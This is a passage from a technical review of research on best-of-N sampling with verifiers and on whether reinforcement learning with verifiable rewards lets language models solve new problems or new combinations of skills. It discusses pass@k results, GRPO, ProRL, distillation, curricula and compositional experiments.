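With the weak verifier, selecting from thousands of samples was worse than taking a single answer, and pessimism prevented this. With better verifiers, best-of-N did about as well as the pessimistic method, or better. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best value of β but did not tune the number of samples for best-of-N. When they did tune it, the two methods performed similarly. The pessimistic method also guards against the worst possible errors, which real verifiers may not make. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another pessimistic method meant to take advantage of this.

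A verifier can usually prefer right answers to wrong ones and still fail at large N. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain this in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* as a race between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of score follow bell curves. If right answers have the higher average but wrong answers' scores vary more, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse, and its accuracy eventually approaches zero. The highest wrong score catches up at roughly

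N = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

A small change in how much the verifier's scores vary can greatly change how many samples are safe. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, about 260 samples are safe. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2 instead, about 270,000 are safe.

Yano and colleagues use this formula to decide when to stop sampling, without knowing which answers are right. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher average belongs to the right answers, and stops before the estimated crossover. If the verifier scores wrong answers higher on average, that assumption fails, and the method cannot detect the failure from the scores alone.

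## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the base language model cannot

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the model writes out its reasoning, and a checker compares the final answer with the known one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so training includes a correct solution only if the model produces one. In programming, the checker runs a set of tests.

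RLVR makes models much more accurate, but in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it lets models solve anything new. They concluded that, given enough attempts, the base model could already solve nearly everything the trained model could, and usually more.

### Learning from a group of answers

A widely used RLVR algorithm called GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer the advantage

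(its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

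Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 8 answers contains no success 99.2% of the time. Even after 20 passes through the training set, or 160 attempts, the model has only a 15% chance of having produced at least one right answer. Training on other problems may raise its success rate on this one, but until it does, this problem contributes almost nothing to training.

### Pass@k as a measure of what a model can solve

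Yue and colleagues compared models by pass@k. Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so they drew a larger number n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)³ would give 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

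When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any of the n answers was right and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the right-hand end of a curve, where the base model does best, is also the noisiest.

The experiments compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion against versions of the same models trained with RLVR. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, a US competition with 30 problems. Each model generated 128 answers per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME and another small competition set. Other experiments tested models on programming and on mathematics with images.

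With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models led on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Programming results were similar. In one block of about 50 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

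Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms to see whether the choice mattered. They tested each version on 821 new competition problems and also continued the GRPO run for three times as long.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% |
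| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

All six algorithms more than doubled pass@1 and changed pass@256 by at most about two points. The trained models' pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so selection was far from its limit. Pass@256 fell more clearly with longer training, dropping by more than 4 points between steps 150 and 450 while pass@1 rose by 3.

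### Lucky guesses and improbable steps

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with a probability of 64%. A success at large k may therefore come from guessing, without any mathematical reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked whether right answers came from valid reasoning by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had a valid solution for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the programming results support them, because the base model also caught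 up on programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

Checkers also reject some correct answers. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted a response as correct if any result the model had marked as final, anywhere in the response, was correct. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Some of RLVR's improvement at k = 1 therefore comes from learning to present answers in the expected form.

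Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers are under the base model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average −log(probability) per token, which is 1 for text that a model predicts perfectly and higher for less predictable text. For two AIME problems, they scored 16 answers from each model. The trained model's answers had perplexities similar to those of the base model's most predictable answers, and they concluded that the base model could have produced the trained model's answers.

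The perplexity test does not fully support that conclusion, and the counts of solved problems are better evidence. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million adds 0.014 to the average negative log-probability per token, which raises the perplexity by about 1.4%. If that token begins the one idea that solves the problem, the base model will almost never find the solution, yet the answer's perplexity will still look ordinary.

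### Why training loses problems

Pass@256 can fall even though RLVR only rewards right answers. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, from October 2026, attributes this to a model using the same strategies across many problems. As in the path-finding experiment in the previous section, favouring whichever strategy works on most problems raises pass@1, but the model then rarely uses the strategy that the remaining problems need. The paper proves that once strategies specialise in different problems like this, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. The proof assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies for every problem, so a model that could match its strategy to the problem would escape the trade-off.

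Chen, Zheng and colleagues blame much of the loss on continuing to train after it has stopped being useful. If 1 of 8 answers to a problem is right, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. It can only concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved.

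They then trained only on problems where all 8 answers were wrong. GRPO would provide no training signal on these problems, because subtracting the group average from identical rewards leaves zero. Their version gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the average, so training still makes the wrong answers less likely and others more likely. For example, if a model uses one wrong approach in 90% of its attempts and a right one in 0.01%, cutting the wrong approach to 10% and scaling up all the others by the same factor raises the right one to 0.09%. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts then rises from 2.5% to 21%.

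This lifted pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Chen, Zheng and colleagues built a full method on the idea, concentrating training on problems with few or no successes. The method mostly kept pass@256 from falling below the base model's. It roughly matched the base model on three benchmarks and raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems. That gain came from directing training at unsolved problems, with no outside information except the checker's verdicts.

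### Longer training with ProRL

Yue and colleagues' experiments used fairly short training runs, and researchers at Nvidia argued that much longer ones would give a different result. They used a method called ProRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. ProRL penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, but periodically replaces the reference with the current model so that the policy can keep changing. The researchers reported that this training expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

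The latest version of *The Invisible Leash?* tests that claim problem by problem. Wu and colleagues gave each trained model and its starting model the same number of attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem, and counted the problems each model solved at least once.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
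| Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are noise. If a model's success rate on a problem is one in n, n attempts include at least one success 63% of the time, so two identical models would get different results on that problem nearly half the time. But such noise produces gains and losses equally often, so it cannot explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

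The raw counts exaggerate how far ProRL's losses outweighed its gains, because its starting model had solved 2,563 problems and failed only 841. ProRL lost 6.8% of the problems the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had failed. For the other five models, the share gained was higher than the share lost.

Most of the gains were outside mathematics, which supplied only 9 of the 48. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested, so longer training did extend what the model could solve there. On others, it only made success more reliable. In a hard graph-colouring puzzle, it raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. In a puzzle about counting legs, it raised pass@1 from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model reached only 30%, compared with 40% for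 the starting model.

The gains also did not always last. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training. On two benchmarks, the model solved more problems than the starting model partway through training, but fewer by the end.

ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted progress by drawing 512 answers per problem instead of 16. A problem with a success rate of 1% then produces at least one right answer 99% of the time, up from 15%. An update based on few samples can also accidentally lower the probability of right answers that weren't sampled, and larger groups make this less likely. The model's mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0, while the original recipe reached 62.0 after 134 hours of further training. These scores measure reliability on single attempts, so they don't show whether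 the model could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

*AuXSpec* (2026) shows a much clearer expansion outside mathematics. It trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal, machine-checkable specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems before RL and 96.3% after it, gaining 33 problems and losing one. The model had already trained on examples of the task before RL, so the extra problems came from RL on its own attempts. The difference from mathematics may arise because pretraining includes vast amounts of school and competition mathematics but few formal specifications, which leaves more room for RL to improve the model.

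### Problems chosen to defeat the base model

On popular mathematics benchmarks, base models solve nearly everything within 1,024 attempts, which leaves little room to detect whether reinforcement learning expands the set of problems they can solve. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a test, *MATH-Beyond*, from problems that the base models fail. They started with 53,682 problems and removed those with ambiguous or hard-to-check answers. They kept problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model failed 16 times but that a much stronger model, o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, could answer correctly. They then ran 21 smaller models on the remaining problems, with 1,024 attempts per problem. This left 181 problems that at least one of these models never solved.

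For any base model, the test set is the problems it failed, so every success by its trained version counts as new.

| Trained model | Method | Problems the base model failed | Now solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | RL | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL v1, 1.5 billion | RL | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion | RL | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | RL | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
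| Qwen3, 8 billion | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

Even the small RL gains may be partly luck. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts. It then has a 63% chance of solving the problem in the next 1,024, without any training. Running the base models again would show how many problems they recover this way. The test also counts only gains, so it cannot show whether a model lost the ability to solve other problems. Skywork-OR1 gained the most of the RL models here, but in Wu and colleagues' comparison it lost 86 problems and gained 26. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think its training recipe, which encourages more varied answers, may explain its higher score on this test.

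Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The student sees complete, correct reasoning for problems it could not have solved, so its own success rate no longer limits what it can learn. Yue and colleagues found the same contrast. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k, while the RL-trained version beat the base model only at small k. In both cases, the distilled models could solve more problems because they learned from a stronger model's solutions. The distilled Qwen3 models had different training data and starting points from the RL models, so the table doesn't measure the difference between the methods exactly, but it does show that models this small can learn to solve these problems.

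Wu and colleagues ran a closer comparison of RL and fine-tuning on written solutions, using the same base model and problems. The fine-tuned model scored 36.0% on Minerva with one attempt and 66.9% with 256, while the RL model scored 40.8% and 55.2%. RL therefore did better than fine-tuning with one attempt, but with 256 it did worse than the base model, which scored 63.2% without either kind of training.

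### Starting RL before pretraining is finished

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues suspected that RL narrows models partly because of the training that usually comes before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), they trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved versions along the way, and applied RL directly to each. In the version saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on school word problems from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. Some RL runs on the earliest versions brought no improvement.

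When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on one written solution per problem and then applied RL to the same problems, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly. They suggest that fine-tuning had already supplied the solutions, so RL could only refine them, while a model that had not been fine-tuned still had new ones to find. Fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem beat RL at k = 8 and k = 32, so varied solutions from outside the model helped more than its own exploration.

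Bansal and colleagues describe the rise in pass@32 as an expansion of what the model can do, but 32 attempts are too few to settle that. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 15% to 81%, but the base model already had a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained model was also often still ahead of the base model at k = 32.

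In their experiments on harder competition problems, direct RL did worse than fine-tuning. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before and after RL but did not increase the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the original model's pretraining did increase that gain. As in the robot experiments with retry data, training on a richer dataset let later practice achieve more.

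### A few worked solutions at the boundary

The June 2026 curriculum method of Cai and colleagues combines outside information with training at a suitable difficulty. In each round, they first have the model attempt every training problem 256 times, and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs for its first success. They choose 10 problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it just fails to solve in 256. A teacher writes structured solutions to these 20, and the model trains on them briefly. It then trains with GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough that it gets some right. After three rounds, the model has trained on about 60 teacher-written solutions, far fewer than ordinary distillation uses.

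Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed 538 test problems in total, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. Gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas losses outnumbered gains in Wu and colleagues' table.

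Some of the starting scores are surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a strong reasoning model, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems in one attempt and 78.2% within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues measured 96.2% within 256 attempts for an older Qwen model with no reasoning training. The settings may have kept the newer model from finishing its answers or presenting them correctly. If so, part of the gain is ability the model already had. On the plain Qwen3-8B model, ordinary RLVR did slightly better than the curriculum at k = 256 on two of the three benchmarks.

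The main comparison also changes two things at once, because ordinary RLVR used neither the teacher's solutions nor the sorted problems. Most likely, the solutions gave the model methods it had rarely or never used, and the easier problems produced enough successes for RL to make those methods reliable.

### What one success in 1,024 attempts is worth

Much of the dispute depends on whether one chooses to call a problem "solvable" when a model solves it once in 1,024 attempts. Such a model is useful if there is an exact checker and computing is cheap. For example, a programmer can run 1,024 candidate programs through the tests and keep the one that passes. Without a checker, the right answer is lost among more than a thousand wrong ones. A vote would not find it either, because an answer that appears only once can at best tie with the others.

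The distinction matters even more when solutions are parts of longer work. If a project needs two results and a model finds each once in 100 attempts, it completes both in one attempt in 10,000. If RL raises each success rate to 90%, the model completes both 81% of the time. RL makes this difference only by making existing behaviour more frequent. Measured by pass@1,024, it adds almost nothing on either problem separately, because the base model would almost certainly solve each one within 1,024 attempts. Testing whether RL can also teach a model to combine skills in ways it never did before requires controlled experiments, which the next section covers.

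It is also unclear whether model size changes any of this. Bigger base models solve more problems on their own, which could leave RL with less to add or give it occasional successes on harder problems to build on. *LUMOS* (2026) found that RL's advantage over fine-tuning narrowed at 32 billion parameters, and suggests that RL builds new ability in smaller models but mainly makes larger ones more efficient. In Wu and colleagues' results, the 14-billion-parameter models gained and lost fewer problems than most of the smaller ones. But these models differ in training as well as size, and *AuXSpec* found a large expansion at 27 billion parameters.

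No published test of this kind appears to cover the largest models of 2026. Such a test would require the version of the model from just before RL, which companies rarely release, and hundreds or thousands of attempts by both versions at problems that the earlier one fails. Bansal and colleagues leave the largest models to future work, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test bigger open models. The companies that train the largest models have both versions and could run the comparison.

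## Learning new combinations of known skills

When a language model solves a mathematics problem it never solved before RL, it may have combined methods in a new way, or it may have become better at recalling something from its pretraining. These explanations are hard to tell apart because few outsiders know what the pretraining text contained. Researchers who study how models combine skills therefore invent tasks that no existing text could cover, such as functions with meaningless names and biographies of people who don't exist. They teach the model each primitive skill (a single step or operation) themselves, so they know which combinations it has never seen.

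### Practising with pairs of functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its letters. They gave the functions meaningless names like func_16. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first solved problems that each used one function, with that function's code in the prompt. The researchers then removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these prompts and its correct solutions, so it had to memorise what each function does.

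They then split the functions into two groups. They used RL to train the model on problems that nested two functions from one group, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and rewarded it only when the final string was correct. The tests nested functions from the other group, which the model had learned individually but had not been trained to combine.

Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although the model had trained only on problems with two. RL on single functions had no such effect. The resulting model was right about 90% of the time with one function, less than 25% with two, and almost never with three. If its only errors were independent slips on individual functions, it should be right about 81% of the time with two and 73% with three.

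On three-function problems, the model trained on single functions ignored the nesting in more than half of its wrong answers, for instance by applying only one of the functions. After RL on pairs of functions, this mistake disappeared, and the most common error was getting an individual function wrong.

Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems reached only 15% with two functions, compared with 64% for RL, and never exceeded 2.6% with three. RL also learns from wrong answers and draws new attempts after every small update. Either difference could explain the gap. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar contrast in a model pretrained entirely on known chains of symbol-rewriting steps. Fine-tuning on successes helped early and then levelled off, while RL solved new problems that the starting model rarely solved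 even with far more samples.

Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found on public benchmarks. On problems with five functions, the gap widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, or roughly 64 more problems solved out of 256. Luck is an unlikely explanation because the answer has to match an exact string.

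This result goes well beyond the starting model's effective support on five-function problems, but RL still depended on successes the model could already produce. During training, the researchers dropped every problem for which all 16 attempts failed, so the model learned only from pairs of functions that it sometimes solved. RL made the model more likely to work through the functions one after another, and that procedure also solves five-function problems.

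Some of this ability carried over to Countdown, a different task in which the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After RL on nested string functions, with no RL on Countdown, it solved 35%, compared with about 20% after RL on single string functions. A model with the same string training but without the Countdown skills failed completely.

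The approach also works on more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems into chains, so that the model needs the answer to one problem to solve the next. After RL on two-part chains, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-part chains, compared with 40% after RL on the separate problems. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters gained 10 to 27 points.

But some kinds of combination are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. RL helped their models with tree shapes they had not practised, but the models still struggled when most of the nesting was on the right, as in 9 − (8 ÷ (1 + 3)).

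### Combining remembered facts with new ones

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested questions that require both recalling memorised facts and using facts in the prompt, which they treated as two separate skills. To name the business partner of a newspaper's new editor, for example, a model may have to find the editor in the prompt and then recall who that person's partner is. The researchers generated thousands of biographies of invented people, connected by 39 relations such as spouse, boss and best friend.

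The tests had three levels. Some questions used a chain of relations from the training questions but asked about different people. Others put familiar relations in a new order. The hardest included at least one relation that had not appeared in any training question. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
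| Supervised training on combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Supervised training on the two separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Separate skills, then RL on the separate skills | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Separate skills, then RL on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Supervised training on separate skills and combined questions | 80% | 63% | 43% |

Training directly on the combined questions gave the best result on familiar chains and the worst on new relations, where the paper reports 18% accuracy in one table and 8% in another. Teaching the skills separately and then using RL on 12,800 combined questions raised accuracy on new relations to 51%.

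Cheng and colleagues conclude that supervised training memorises patterns, while RL can build new combinations if the model already has the separate skills. But in the last row of the table, supervised training reached 43% on new relations when its data included the separate skills, so their absence accounts for most of the failure in the first row. Reading facts from the prompt may be especially important, because a model trained only on that skill correctly answered 70% of its own type of question about new relations, compared with 4% for a model trained only to recall memorised facts.

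Having the separate skills also affected how much RL could improve a model. Models given supervised training on a tenth or a fifth of the combined questions started RL about as accurate as the model with separate skills, but RL barely improved them. Retry data had a similar effect in the robot hand experiments.

The researchers used pass@k to test whether RL had created a new ability or amplified an old one. When the model started with separate skills, the version after RL was still clearly ahead of the version before RL at 512 attempts per question. When the model started with supervised training on combined questions, the version before RL had caught up by 32 attempts. The researchers interpret the lasting gap as new ability and the closing gap as amplification.

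The lasting gap is good evidence that RL extended what the model could practically solve. But the model already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly before RL, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. As with the string functions, it learned a procedure from the questions it got right and could use it on others.

RL mostly improved how the model connected one fact to the next. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RL, its first mistake moved from about 19% to 72% of the way through the chain. Before RL, 86% of these mistakes involved facts in the prompt, and afterward 70% involved facts from memory. A reward for combining facts correctly could not help much when the model had failed to memorise one of them.

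### Measuring steps and complete solutions separately

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL teaches a model new abilities depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu proposes two measurements to make before RL begins.

Full-solution support is how readily the model produces a complete, correct solution within a practical number of attempts. It is effective support applied to correct solutions, and Qu measures it by pass@k at the largest practical k. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out each necessary step when told which step to do and given the intermediate result. It equals the success rate on the weakest step, so a model that performs three steps with 95%, 90% and 40% accuracy has a primitive coverage of 40%.

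Together, the measurements define three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Individual steps | Expected effect of RL | Suggested training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Large gain with one attempt, small gain with many | Ordinary RL |
| Composition-limited | Rare or never seen | Reliable | Gains at every number of attempts if some solutions earn rewards, otherwise little or none | Examples of combination, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress |
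| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never seen | At least one unreliable | Little or none | Teach the missing step before or alongside RL |

A model can also solve complete problems while failing tests of the individual steps. Qu treats this as a sign of a problem with the measurement. The model may be solving the problem another way or have memorised the answer, or the tests may present the steps in an unfamiliar form.

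In this protocol, the researcher first divides correct solutions into steps. These solutions can come from people, a stronger model or a program, but not from the model after RL. The researcher then samples many attempts, reads some of the successful ones to check for lucky guesses, and tests each step separately. The thresholds that separate the regimes should suit the number of attempts made during RL, and the researcher must set them before seeing the training results.

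Another test gives the model the first part of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest. If it succeeds much more often with this help, it may be having trouble choosing and connecting steps. But it may also succeed more often because a shorter problem offers fewer chances for error. If a problem has three steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes 12.5% of problems alone and 50% when given the first two steps, even if it has no trouble connecting them.

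### Perfect steps without a complete solution

Qu tested these ideas on two operations for five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end. Operation G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 9 becomes 2. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. A program checked every intermediate result as well as the final answer.

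Some models learned only F by supervised training, and others learned both operations. Some of each kind then made one pass through 100 or 300 worked examples that combined F and G. Every model received the same RL training, repeated three times. The table shows the average success rate with one attempt, before and after RL:

| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
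|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The models that had learned both operations performed each one almost perfectly, but before RL none of them solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. RL did not improve the two Qwen models. Even if a model has mastered every primitive skill, RL can't teach it to combine them if it never samples a complete solution, because there is no success to reward.

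Supervised training on just 100 examples of combination removed this obstacle. All three models began to produce some complete solutions, and RL then raised their success rates by 27 to 43 percentage points. For Qwen3, RL also raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%, so it did more than amplify solutions that were already easy to find. With 300 examples, that share was already 89% before RL, and most of the gain from RL was in reliability on a single attempt.

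The models that had learned only F needed more examples. Training on 100 did not help them, but training on 300 produced occasional solutions that RL could reinforce. Knowing the primitive skills therefore seems to reduce how much supervision a model needs, although the models that knew G had also received more training overall.

Gemma is the apparent exception, because RL took it from no observed successes to 48% without any examples of the skills being combined. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples each. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded in about one in 21,000 attempts, which was apparently enough to get RL started. A test on 150 problems could easily miss a success rate this low. Qu doesn't give the same counts for the Qwen models, which would help confirm that those models failed because they had no successes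 at all.

The experiment is stronger evidence for full-solution support as a predictor than for primitive coverage. The models trained on F and 300 combinations scored about zero on tests of G by itself, even though they used G in correct solutions, so the step tests missed a skill the models had. Qu acknowledges that the study doesn't yet show that adding primitive coverage improves on predictions from full-solution support alone.

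Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a similar need for examples. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with 11 symbols standing for the numbers 0 to 10 in a scrambled order. Some training sets included problems with two linked parts, while others covered only the skills needed for each part. They then used RL to train the model on problems with three to five linked parts. RL helped substantially if the model had already seen two-part problems, but otherwise had no effect.

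Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that this result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had seen no worked examples of nested functions before RL. The length of the practice problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started RL on problems with two functions, which their model could sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of at least three parts. RL on two-part problems without worked examples would test this explanation.

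### The arithmetic of more reliable steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain new abilities as the result of the model getting better at individual steps, without any special skill for combining them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5. If the steps are independent, the chance of a complete solution is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If RL raises each probability to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9^10, or about 35%, which is about 350 times as high.

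Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented kinds of algebra, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube and another on the rotors of a simplified Enigma machine. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with RL on problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. RL raised the success rate to at least 12.5% on 22.6% of the test problems that a starting model had failed 128 times. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%.

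They also tested each step of the longer problems separately, supplying the correct result of the previous step, and multiplied the success rates. After RL, this product correlated strongly with success on the whole problem, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. The two therefore rise together, but they aren't necessarily equal. RL did not improve every step, and Llama and Gemma in particular got worse at some operations they had previously done well.

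Wang and colleagues conclude that RL creates a new capability by amplifying existing ones. But 128 failures by the starting model are weak evidence that it lacked the capability. In the paper's worked example, a solution requires five steps, each with a probability of 0.3, so the model completes it 0.24% of the time. A model with that success rate would fail all of its first 128 attempts 73% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 92% of the time. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore have already been within the starting model's effective support.

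The multiplication also fails badly in other experiments. It predicts nearly perfect scores for Qu's models that had learned both operations, but they scored zero. It predicts 73% on problems with three functions for Yuan and colleagues' model trained on single functions, but the model solved almost none. The formula leaves out the chance that the model carries out the steps in sequence and passes each result to the next. This was probably easy in Wang and colleagues' task, because the problems looked like ordinary expressions with several operations, and the models had seen many of those in pretraining.

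He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, make this precise. They prove that

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single steps in training,

where C is large if the whole task often leads to situations that are rare in the single-step training. At best, C equals the number of steps. Ten steps with an error rate of 1% then fail at most 10% of the time, close to the 9.6% that multiplication gives.

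At worst, the bound allows complete failure. Suppose one kind of situation makes up one in 1,000 single-step examples but comes up in every full task. A model that always gets it wrong can still be 99.9% accurate on single steps, yet it fails every full task. Some tasks have separate branches whose results the model must later combine. Single-step examples never include a situation where several operations are ready at once, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee that the model will handle such situations correctly.

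He et al. tested this with RL on common data structures, such as lists and search trees. Training on single operations made a 4-billion-parameter model better at those operations but helped little with sequences of them, while training on sequences improved both. The contrast was greatest on a task with branches, where all the models did the individual steps almost perfectly, but the score of the one trained on single steps fell to nearly zero on larger problems. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately through RL usually failed when a problem required both.

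### Whether a new combination is still selection

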